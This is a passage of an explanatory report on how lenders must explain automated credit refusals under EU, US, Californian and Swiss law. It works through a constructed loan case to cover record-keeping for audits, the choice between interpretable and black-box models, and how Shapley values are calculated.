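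The explanation must cover the *assessment*, so it must contain more than a list of reasons. In the constructed case, the lender would have to explain that it scores applicants, that the threshold is 565, how the applicant's circumstances produced her score of 510, and what the officer did with the result. The directive does not specify what its reference to risks covers. It could include the chance that the credit record is wrong or that the score predicts poorly for someone with an unusual income.

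The directive's scope is narrower than the GDPR's. It protects consumers, so it does not cover people who borrow for their business, and it generally excludes loans above €100,000.

The applicant also has to know which company is the creditor, which is not always obvious. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026) describes an Italian case in which an employee of Poste Italiane, the postal company, applied through a portal for a BancoPosta loan. The lender was Deutsche Bank. She complained that when the bank refused her, it entered her existing financial commitments and net income in a shared platform that Poste staff used. Italy's data protection authority adopted two decisions on her complaint in October 2026. Reasons for a refusal are personal data too, so a control that sends accurate reasons to everyone who handled the application may meet the lender's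 duty to explain the refusal but breach its duty to protect the applicant's data.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and its timetable

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal effects or a similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The annex includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. Article 86 excludes the annex's critical infrastructure category.

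The person may ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right still applies when a human makes the decision. Explaining the system's role is most useful in such cases, because it should show whether the officer weighed the score or merely passed it on.

Formally, this right, set out in Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, although an amendment adopted that July postponed related rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI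 Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the general date still applies to provisions without a date of their own.

But the Article 86 right exists only for decisions based on a high-risk system, and Article 6(2), in Section 1 of Chapter III, is the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk. An applicant could argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring, so it is clear which systems Article 86 covers. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6(2) applies.

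The lender has the better argument under the amended Article 111(2). When a high-risk system was in use before the relevant date in Chapter III, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. For credit scoring, the date is most naturally read as 2 December 2027, and every scoring system that lenders use in 2026 predates it. On this reading, Article 86 does not yet entitle a refused applicant to an explanation, and it still will not after December 2027 if the lender has left an old system essentially unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

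A lender would be unwise to base its controls on that exemption. It would have to prove when it put the system into service and that it has made no significant changes since, which may be difficult because models are often retrained. An auditor could ask for the change log and the name of the person who decided whether each change was significant.

The Act's definition of an AI system may also exclude the constructed case. It covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, so coverage depends on how the lender set its deductions, as it does under the American model risk guidance. Round numbers picked by a manager probably involve no inference, and Article 86 would not apply to them.

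Even when a decision falls within Article 86, the article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also leaves the GDPR in place. Article 86 will therefore add little for consumers who are refused loans. It should matter more in areas such as recruitment, where software may rank the candidates before a manager chooses one.

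### American adverse action notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor that turns down an application to give reasons, however it reached the decision. The creditor generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. It can either state its reasons then or tell the applicant that she may ask for them within 60 days.

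The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B states that telling an applicant they failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient. In the constructed case, "your score was 510 and you needed 565" would be true but unlawful as the only explanation. The official commentary adds that reasons based on a scoring system must relate to factors it actually scored, and that a creditor may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

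The commentary also lets a creditor find the principal reasons in a score by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the threshold, or with the average for all applicants. The creditor may use another method if it produces substantially similar results. The two comparisons can give different answers. If most people who narrowly pass also have low incomes, an applicant's low income may hardly count as a reason in a comparison with that group but rank high in a comparison with all applicants. An auditor should find out which comparison the creditor chose and whether it used the same one throughout the year.

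If the refusal relied even partly on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a further notice. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used with the main factors behind it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The lender must also say that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The CJEU took nearly the opposite approach in SCHUFA, treating the agency as a decision-maker so that somebody would have to explain the score.

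Regulation B has no exception for trade secrets. An exception is less necessary there than under the GDPR, because a creditor can state its principal reasons without revealing the weights. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed narrowing the regulation's rules on discrimination but did not propose changing the duty to give reasons.

### California's rules on automated decisions

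California's privacy regulator completed its rules in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the provisions on that technology. Significant decisions include those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An officer who has formal authority but has never been trained to read a score does not qualify. This test is more useful than "solely automated" because an auditor can check each part of it.

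The business must notify people before it uses the decision-making technology. Afterwards, a consumer may ask why the business used it, how it processed her information to produce its output, and how the business used that output in the decision. The rules let the business withhold trade secrets without first submitting them to a regulator or court, a step the CJEU requires.

For the applicant in the constructed case, the more serious problem is that the underlying statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, exempts personal information that a company collects under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs financial privacy. That information usually includes what a person tells a lender when she applies for a personal loan. So although the rules name lending among the decisions they cover, many borrowers will have to rely on the federal notice instead.

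### Switzerland

Switzerland is outside the EU, but since September 2023 its data protection act has required controllers to inform people of decisions that are based exclusively on automated processing and have legal consequences for them or affect them considerably. If a person asks for access to her data, the controller must also tell her the logic behind the decision. She may state her position and ask for a human to review the result. Decisions connected with a contract are exempt only if the person got what she asked for, so a refused loan is not exempt.

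CDBF expects Swiss law to follow the CJEU's interpretation in principle, since the right derives from the GDPR. The algorithm would usually remain a business secret. But the penalties differ, because under Swiss law a private individual who wilfully gives false or incomplete information in response to an access request can face a criminal fine of up to 250,000 francs. A compliance officer at the lender therefore has a personal reason to make sure the explanation is true.

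### The duties applied to the refused loan

The table assumes that the applicant in the constructed case applied for a personal loan of less than €100,000 in the jurisdiction concerned.

| Duty | What triggers it | Who must answer | What she could get | Where it may fail her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision, or a score that largely determines one | The lender, or the agency whose score was decisive | Which of her data counted and how, perhaps including the 570 she would have scored without high debt | A loan officer really made the decision |
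| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An assessment involving automated processing | The lender | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a human review | She cannot tell which company is the lender |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output | The lender, as deployer | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | The system predates December 2027, or is not AI |
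| US Regulation B | A refusal of credit by any method | The lender | The specific principal reasons, such as the missed payment and high debt | The notice need not say what would have changed the result |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A refusal based partly on a credit report | The lender | The agency's name, any score used, a free report and a way to dispute errors | The agency does not have to explain the refusal |
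| California's rules | A significant decision without real human involvement | The business using the technology | The logic, the output and how the business used it | Financial privacy law covers her data |
| Swiss data protection act | An exclusively automated decision | The lender, as controller | The logic of the decision and a human review | A loan officer really made the decision |

A lender that operates in several of these jurisdictions cannot safely send the same short letter everywhere. A letter that told applicants only what would have changed the result would mention high debt and leave out the missed payment. That might be enough for a European court under the GDPR, but it would probably breach Regulation B, because the missed payment took 50 points off the applicant's score and is hard not to count as a principal reason. A letter that listed only the point deductions could satisfy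 Regulation B without explaining the assessment as the Consumer Credit Directive requires.

The demand for a concise explanation also conflicts with the applicant's interest in checking it. CK could have tested the company's account against the full list that the Vienna court had in mind, but a short description of principles would leave her relying on the company's word. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites three German researchers who found that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong. If that is right, an applicant may receive everything she is legally entitled to and still not know whether she has grounds for a complaint. Somebody with access to the full method has to check the company's account for her, but in most cases no regulator or court will look at her file.

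Under the GDPR, the Swiss act and California's rules, a lender can reduce its duty to explain by giving its officers a real say in decisions. That may improve the decisions, but an officer's judgement can be just as hard to understand as a score, and the person refused has the same need for reasons. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, an officer's involvement does not reduce the duty to explain if the consumer's assessment involves automated processing.

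A self-employed plumber in the EU who is refused a loan for a van may have no clear right to the reasons. The Consumer Credit Directive does not apply because he is not borrowing as a consumer. If a loan officer carefully considered his credit score before refusing him, Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply either, because the decision was not solely automated. He can still obtain a copy of his personal data. Article 86 of the AI Act is broad enough to cover him, but probably not before December 2027, and perhaps not then if the lender keeps its old system. In the United States, he would already be entitled to ask for the reasons, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers business credit.

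## Keeping a record from which a decision can be reconstructed

A lender can explain a refusal only if it can still establish how it made the decision. By the time an applicant complains, the lender may have replaced its model, and the officer who handled her file may have left. An auditor who arrives a year later should not have to rely on what the model's builders remember. The lender therefore needs records from which a competent outsider can reproduce an individual past decision.

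A decision can be reconstructed even if nobody can interpret the model that made it. If a lender kept its neural network, the applicant's data and the settings, an auditor can usually rerun the network and get the same score. The hypothetical lender's scoring table is simple enough to apply by hand, but an auditor cannot reproduce a decision from it if nobody kept the version in force when the decision was made.

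### Reconstruction as an audit test

The auditor should choose the case herself, because a lender could offer one whose file it had tidied beforehand. In the constructed case she would then use only stored records to:

1. recalculate the applicant's score from the data the lender held that day;
2. apply the threshold then in force;
3. produce the reasons again with the same method and settings;
4. compare the score, the result and the reasons with the refusal letter.

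She should also write down every question she has to ask the staff. If a data scientist has to tell her that a column headed "D2" means debt payments after rent, the record has a gap, even if the answer is right. She would be relying on inquiry, the weakest evidence in the PCAOB's ranking.

The lender could turn the test into a control objective: "For any refusal in the past three years, someone outside the credit and data science teams can reproduce the score, the result and the reasons within one working day, using only stored records." An auditor could sample 25 refusals, covering every model version used in that time, and report how many she reproduced and the step at which she failed on each of the rest.

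The auditor also needs records of how the lender built and approved the model, because reproducing the score of 510 does not show that the deductions behind it are justified.

### What the record has to contain

The same records supply much of what a lender has to tell applicants. According to *Part 2* of the ICO's guidance, the practical part, organisations can draw most of the six types of explanation from their governance decisions and documentation.

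The record starts with the purpose for which the lender approved the model. Suppose the lender in our example drew up its table for car loans, where it can repossess the car, and a branch later used the table for unsecured personal loans. The arithmetic would always be correct, so without a dated statement of purpose, the auditor would not discover that nobody had approved this use.

The lender should record the source of the loan data it used to set the deductions, and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned that data. If it calculated the 50-point deduction from homeowners' repayments alone, the deduction may be wrong for tenants, and a missing record would hide that. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard this documentation as slow and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once. They connect poor documentation with undetected demographic bias and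 inaccuracies, especially in datasets from outside vendors.

The lender should also keep the test results of the models it rejected. If it uses a neural network, it may tell its supervisor that no simpler model was accurate enough. Nobody can check that claim if the lender kept only the network's results, and its developers may have rejected a readable model that performed just as well.

A version number should identify the exact model and surrounding software that produced a score, since a change in how a program rounds income can alter scores even if the model stays the same. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that when a model updates itself as new data arrive, it is unclear what counts as a change. For record-keeping, the lender can avoid the question by saving a copy of the model at every update. Without version records, an auditor cannot detect unapproved changes.

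A lender can also move the threshold without changing the model, so the threshold needs its own dated entry. Suppose the lender in this example raised it from 545 to 565 on 1 August. An applicant who scored 550 in July got a loan, but another with the same score in September did not. Without a record of the change, the auditor could not tell whether a manager had approved a new threshold or one branch had become stricter.

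The same score can yield different reasons depending on how it is explained, as happens with the two comparisons open to American lenders. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that more than half of firms used three or more explainability methods. The lender should record the method, the comparison group and, if the method draws random samples, the seed (the number that fixes the draw). Otherwise it could pick whichever reasons sounded best for each applicant, and the auditor would not know.

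Records of what staff did are often the least detailed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It wants to see a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the event that triggers an intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events, even if they include model versions, can miss failures that arise when people are unclear about their roles or do not exercise their oversight. In the constructed case, an entry reading "confirmed by officer" would not show that he had confirmed forty refusals in three minutes.

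Known limits belong in the record, with the date the lender learned of them. For example, tests in the spring might show that the constructed table often misjudges people with less than a year of credit history. If the lender kept refusing such people in the autumn and had no dated entry, it could later claim that it hadn't known about the fault.

The last item is the log of the individual case. Without it, an auditor could learn exactly how the lender scores people and still not discover that the lender had counted someone else's missed payment against this applicant.

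### The refused loan, logged twice

This log entry for the constructed refusal would permit reconstruction.

| Field | Entry (constructed case) |
|---|---|
| Application | No. 20418, unsecured personal loan, scored 14 September 2026, 10:42 |
| Income | €1,600 a month, from August payslip |
| Debt payments | €720 a month, from credit report of 14 September |
| Missed payments | One, March 2026, from the same report |
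| Scoring table | Version 4.2, with file fingerprint |
| Threshold | 565, in force since 1 August 2026 |
| Score and result | 510, below threshold |
| Reasons | Every deduction, joint deductions listed separately |
| Officer | No. 31 opened the file at 10:50, had authority to override, found no other income, confirmed refusal at 11:04 |
| Letter | Sent 15 September, copy stored |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor can use it to confirm that the archived copy of version 4.2 is the one the lender used. In that version, income below €1,800 a month counts as low, and debt payments above 40% of income count as high. The applicant's payments are 45% of her income, so both deductions apply, along with the joint one. The auditor arrives at 510 and can compare each deduction with the letter.

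The next entry looks just as thorough.

| Field | Entry (constructed case) |
|---|---|
| Application | No. 20418, unsecured personal loan, scored 14 September 2026, 10:42 |
| Applicant's data | Income €1,600, debt payments €720, one missed payment, each with its source |
| Scoring model | Retail credit score, approved by the credit committee |
| Threshold | 565, in force since 1 August 2026 |
| Score and result | 510, below threshold |
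| Reasons | Every deduction, joint deductions listed separately |
| Officer | No. 31, with times, authority and note |
| Letter | Sent 15 September, copy stored |

A reviewer who checked only that every field was filled in would accept the record. But suppose the lender was replacing version 4.1 of its table with version 4.2 that week, one branch at a time. The two versions define low income and high debt the same way, but their deductions differ.

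| Constructed case | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | −30 | −30 |
| High debt | −40 | −40 |
| Missed payment | −70 | −50 |
| Low income and high debt together | None | −20 |
| **Applicant's score** | **510** | **510** |
| Her score without the missed payment | 580, approved | 560, refused |
| Her score without high debt | 550, refused | 570, approved |

Both versions give 510, so the auditor cannot tell from the score which one the lender used. The version matters if the applicant later proves that the missed payment was not hers, because without that mistake the lender would have approved her under version 4.1 but still refused her under version 4.2.

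The auditor can't rely on the letter to tell which version calculated the score, because the letter is what she is testing. It lists a 50-point deduction for the missed payment, which points to version 4.2. But if the lender had updated its letter-writing software before its scoring software, the letter would give version 4.2's reasons for a version 4.1 score, and it would be false even though the deductions added up. To prevent this, the scoring software should log its own version when it calculates the score.

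### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has separate rules for technical documentation, logs and instructions for use. They apply to credit scoring and other Annex III systems from December 2027, and to AI in products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the logging rule. Recital 71 justifies keeping records as a way to trace how a system works, check that it complies and monitor it in use.

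Under Article 11, the provider must write the technical documentation before it sells the system or puts it into service, and keep it up to date. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must create.

Annex IV sets the minimum contents. They cover much of the record described above, but mostly at the level of the system.

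| Part of the record | What Annex IV requires | What an auditor may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended purpose | How the deployer really uses the system |
| Data | Where training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them | The applicant's own data |
| Model choice | Key design choices, their rationale and any trade-offs | Results for rejected models |
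| Version | The version, its relation to earlier ones and relevant changes | Which version scored this applicant |
| Threshold | The main classification choices | A threshold set by the deployer |
| Explanation method | Technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | The settings behind one letter |
| Staff | An assessment of the human oversight needed | What the officer did |
| Known limits | Expected accuracy, including for specific groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Whether the officer knew of them |

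Annex IV also requires test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. The dates help an auditor spot a justification written after a complaint.

Most of what the table shows as missing would have to come from logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Explaining a decision to the person affected is not among these purposes.

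Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for credit scoring and does not mention model versions. A lender could argue that logs must still record the model version, because a provider would find it hard to trace a substantial modification without it, but the lender should put the requirement in its contract rather than rely on that argument.

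The deployer is mainly entitled to the instructions for use under Article 13. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs. They must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". If a provider sells a score with no means of explaining it, the lender may find no such description in the instructions.

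The retention periods differ widely. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, but Article 19 requires them to keep the logs they hold for only six months at minimum. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, and only for logs "under their control". An auditor reviewing a decision eight months later might therefore find a full description of the model but no logs about the applicant. This is less likely at a bank, because financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. A lender cannot keep everything forever, because the GDPR limits how long it may hold personal data.

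Technical standards could fill in some of this detail. Standards bodies have drafted ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Auditors can borrow criteria from these drafts. The amended Act sets fixed start dates for the high-risk rules, although the European Commission had proposed tying them to the availability of standards and other support. Under Annex IV, providers must list the harmonised standards they applied. They cannot cite a draft as one, because a standard is harmonised only once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal. A provider that applied no harmonised standards must describe its own solutions in detail.

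### When another company built the model

A lender that buys its model owes the applicant an explanation, but the provider has much of the evidence. Jankov and Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log what they send to an outside AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, configuration or thresholds that shaped the result. The provider may depend on a cloud company and on a model that somebody else updates, so a contract with the provider alone may not secure all of that evidence.

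British financial firms have for some time reported difficulty understanding the AI they use. Of the 118 firms that answered the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 46% said they only partly understood their AI and 34% said they understood it completely.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published with the FCA in October, distinguishes AI systems that firms bought from those they built. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for their own systems. Among the systems that firms considered most important, the third-party share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53%. About 54% of respondents said that applying model risk principles to vendors' models was a governance difficulty.

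These figures do not show whether understanding has improved, because "deep knowledge" of third-party systems differs from "complete understanding" of all AI. The respondents changed too. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied, 105 of them to the full survey, and that the regulators warned against direct comparisons with earlier years. Firms were also judging their own knowledge, so some of the 77% might be unable to reproduce a decision from last year.

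In the same survey, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. For an auditor, a provider's statement that its model works is close to inquiry. A contract is more useful if it gives the lender the means to check. The lender could require the provider to:

- return a version identifier with every score, and announce changes before making them;
- keep retired versions in working order for as long as applicants can dispute decisions, and rescore stored applications on request;
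- disclose the method and settings behind any reasons it supplies;
- hand over the logs in a readable form, including when the contract ends;
- show the technical documentation to the lender's auditor, in confidence if necessary;
- allow the lender to test the model with invented applications.

The last term matters because such tests are useful to a lender and some licences may forbid them. For example, a lender can resubmit the same 200 stored applications every month. If a score changes but the version identifier does not, the provider has changed something without announcing it. The lender will miss any change that does not affect those 200 applications.

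Another test is sensitivity analysis, in which the lender changes the inputs and checks how the score changes. Suppose the lender in the constructed example had bought version 4.2 and could see only the final scores. Removing low income would raise the applicant's score by 50 points, and removing high debt would raise it by 60. Removing both would raise it by 90 rather than 110. The lender could infer from the 20-point difference that the model makes a joint deduction for low income and high debt. With three yes-or-no facts, the lender could test all eight combinations and recover every deduction, but with forty such facts there would be more than a trillion combinations.

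Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that supervisors vary in how far they accept such substitutes. The 2011 American guidance, since replaced, let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking against other models when a vendor withheld information. Japan's Financial Services Agency concedes that validation may have to use the best information available.

All these tests examine the version running now. If an applicant disputes a refusal from September and the provider replaced the model in October, the lender can reproduce her score only if somebody kept the old version. In negotiation, a lender should therefore be more reluctant to give up access to retired versions than any other term on the list.

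## Choosing a model and a method for extracting reasons

With complete records, a lender can rerun an old decision and get the same score, but it still has to turn that score into reasons. How hard this is depends on whether the lender uses a model that people can read directly or a more complex one whose reasons it must extract afterwards.

### Models that people can read

A scorecard, like the table in the constructed case, adds or subtracts points for facts about a person. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions. A generalised additive model adds up separate functions, each of which depends on one input or a pair of inputs. In the notation of *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), a paper on fitting such models to individual users, one might look like this:

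f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

An analyst can draw each single-input function as a curve and each pair function as a heat map. The constructed scoring table is a very simple additive model. Its income function is a 30-point step at €1,800 a month, and its only pair function deducts 20 points when an applicant has both low income and high debt.

If each adverse fact is a mark, the table allows only eight kinds of applicant.

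| Marks on file (constructed case) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 650 | Approved |
| Low income | 620 | Approved |
| High debt | 610 | Approved |
| Missed payment | 600 | Approved |
| Low income and missed payment | 570 | Approved |
| Low income and high debt | 560 | Refused |
| High debt and missed payment | 560 | Refused |
| All three | 510 | Refused |

The lender therefore refuses anyone who has high debt and at least one other mark. This rule is a decision tree that reproduces every decision but not the scores.

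Even these models become unreadable if they are large enough. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. An additive model with 20 inputs and a function for every pair of inputs would have 190 heat maps. An auditor should therefore look at the model the lender built before accepting that its type makes it interpretable.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

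The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She reasons that an explanation that matched a complex model completely would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the person reading it cannot tell whether their own case is one of them.

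An explanation can also match a model's results while giving the wrong reasons for them. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that does not. Similarly, a lender's explanation could cite an applicant's postcode when the model had used only her income.

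Rudin also has practical objections to COMPAS. It does not account for how serious the current charge is, and she suspects many judges do not know this, so they may not adjust for it. The tool also needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, which is what most lenders have. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity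 grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct faults in the data.

She explains such results by arguing that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and her hypothesis is that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Even if she is right, finding that model can take a lot of computation and analysts with the right training, which she admits many organisations lack.

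Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker rule, which would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. The hypothetical lender could adopt the weaker rule as a control objective: "Before the lender approves a complex model, the file includes a readable model's results on the same test data." An auditor should also check that the developers tuned both models with equal care, since Rudin complains that researchers often neglect the baseline.

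### How much accuracy is at stake

Credit scoring researchers often describe the choice as one between interpretability and predictive performance. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) contrasts logistic regression, which is traditional and readable, with ensembles of decision trees, which predict better but are hard to interpret. The best-known ensembles are boosted trees, which combine many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

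The size of the gap depends on which readable model one tests. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. It rated the methods on the Elo scale, where a method with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on about ten datasets out of eleven. It also measured how far each method fell short of the best one on each dataset.

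| Method, tuned and ensembled | Readable? | Elo | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Yes | 919 | 30.6% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model | Yes | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| LightGBM, a form of boosted trees | No | 1,532 | 8.3% |

At these ratings, LightGBM should beat the additive model on about 80% of datasets. But the additive model closes nearly three quarters of the gap between linear models and LightGBM. A lender that compares its black box only with logistic regression will therefore overstate how much performance it would lose by using an interpretable model.

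Since then, opaque models have pulled further ahead. The leaders are now tabular foundation models. These neural networks are pretrained on large numbers of tables and predict a new case from example rows. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of them, includes an October 2026 leaderboard on which a model called TabFM has an Elo rating of 1,781 and a gap of 6.6%. LightGBM ranks 25th of 99, with a rating of 1,411 and a gap of 17.1%. Its gap is about twice the 2025 figure because the best methods have improved. TabFM's lead over LightGBM is smaller on BeyondArena, a larger collection of 142 datasets, where their ratings are 1,274 and 1,150.

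These models are also quick to set up. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the fast version of its model trained in less than a second per thousand rows, while tuned LightGBM took more than six minutes. But *TabAbax* warns that mislabelled example rows can degrade predictions without any visible sign. To reproduce a past decision, a lender would have to keep the example rows as well as the model, and those rows may be other customers' data.

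Other comparisons are more favourable to readable models. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, though their advantage had narrowed over time. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested seven additive models against five black-box models on 20 datasets and found the additive models competitive.

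In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested their own additive model on a benchmark of 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into classes. They then removed regions of the data from training and tested the model on those regions. On 18 of 22 datasets, it lost less accuracy than LightGBM. A lender might see a similar benefit when it starts receiving applications from people unlike its past customers, but these tests involved predicting quantities from purely numerical data, which is a different task from approving a loan. The model uses every pair of inputs, so it could be tedious to read.

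Additive models do worst when the outcome depends on several inputs at once (*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, 2026). Performance also depends on the type of prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared only interpretable methods, on 216 datasets. Additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were clearly better than the others at predicting quantities. Most methods performed about equally well at sorting cases into two classes, which is closer to what a lender does.

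No general benchmark can settle which model a particular lender should use. Suppose the lender tests two models on 10,000 past loans, and a neural network classifies 8,850 correctly while an additive model classifies 8,820 correctly. By choosing the network, the lender would give up a model it can read for 30 more correct classifications, a difference that may be due to chance. If the difference were 300 loans, the case for the network would be much stronger, and some of the people who benefited would be applicants the additive model had wrongly refused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let firms use better-performing models that are harder to explain if they add adequate safeguards.

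The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* leans towards readable models for credit and for any social or demographic data. It also describes how some banks and insurers use a readable model for decisions about customers and train an opaque "challenger" on the same data as a benchmark. This guidance is good practice and not a statutory code, according to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining AI in practice*, so an auditor could not treat the use of an opaque model as a breach of it.

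### Shapley values

A lender that chooses a complex model needs a post hoc method. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of the two such methods that British financial firms use most, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. It divides the difference between a person's score and a reference score among the inputs.

Suppose the reference in the constructed case is an applicant with no marks, who scores 650. The refused applicant scores 510, so SHAP divides the difference of −140 points among her three marks. It starts with the reference applicant, adds the marks one at a time and measures how much the score falls at each step. The order matters because low income lowers the score by 30 points if it is added before high debt, but by 50 if it is added after, when it also triggers the joint deduction. SHAP therefore averages each mark's effect over every possible order.

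| Order in which the marks arrive (constructed case) | Low income | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, payment | −30 | −60 | −50 |
| Income, payment, debt | −30 | −60 | −50 |
| Debt, income, payment | −50 | −40 | −50 |
| Debt, payment, income | −50 | −40 | −50 |
| Payment, income, debt | −30 | −60 | −50 |
| Payment, debt, income | −50 | −40 | −50 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−40** | **−50** | **−50** |

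The values add up to −140. The general formula for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S of inputs other than i, and s is the size of S. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which the inputs before i are exactly those in S. For low income, the formula gives ⅓(−30) + ⅙(−50) + ⅙(−30) + ⅓(−50), which is −40.

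High debt and the missed payment have the same Shapley value, but removing the debt mark would raise her score to 570 and get her the loan, while removing the missed payment would raise it only to 560, which is not enough. The Shapley value for debt is lower than the 60 points she would gain from removing the debt mark, because it splits the joint deduction equally between income and debt.

The values also depend on the reference. If the reference applicant had missed a payment too, she would score 600, and SHAP would divide only −90 points. Income would still get −40 and debt −50, but the missed payment would get zero, even though it lowered the refused applicant's score by 50 points. If the reference applicant had a low income instead of a missed payment, income would get zero and debt would get −60.

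Software usually averages over a sample of people. If half the sample had no marks and half had one missed payment, the missed payment would get −25. A lender could make a common problem look unimportant by comparing applicants with people who share it. American lenders make the same choice when they pick a comparison group under Regulation B.

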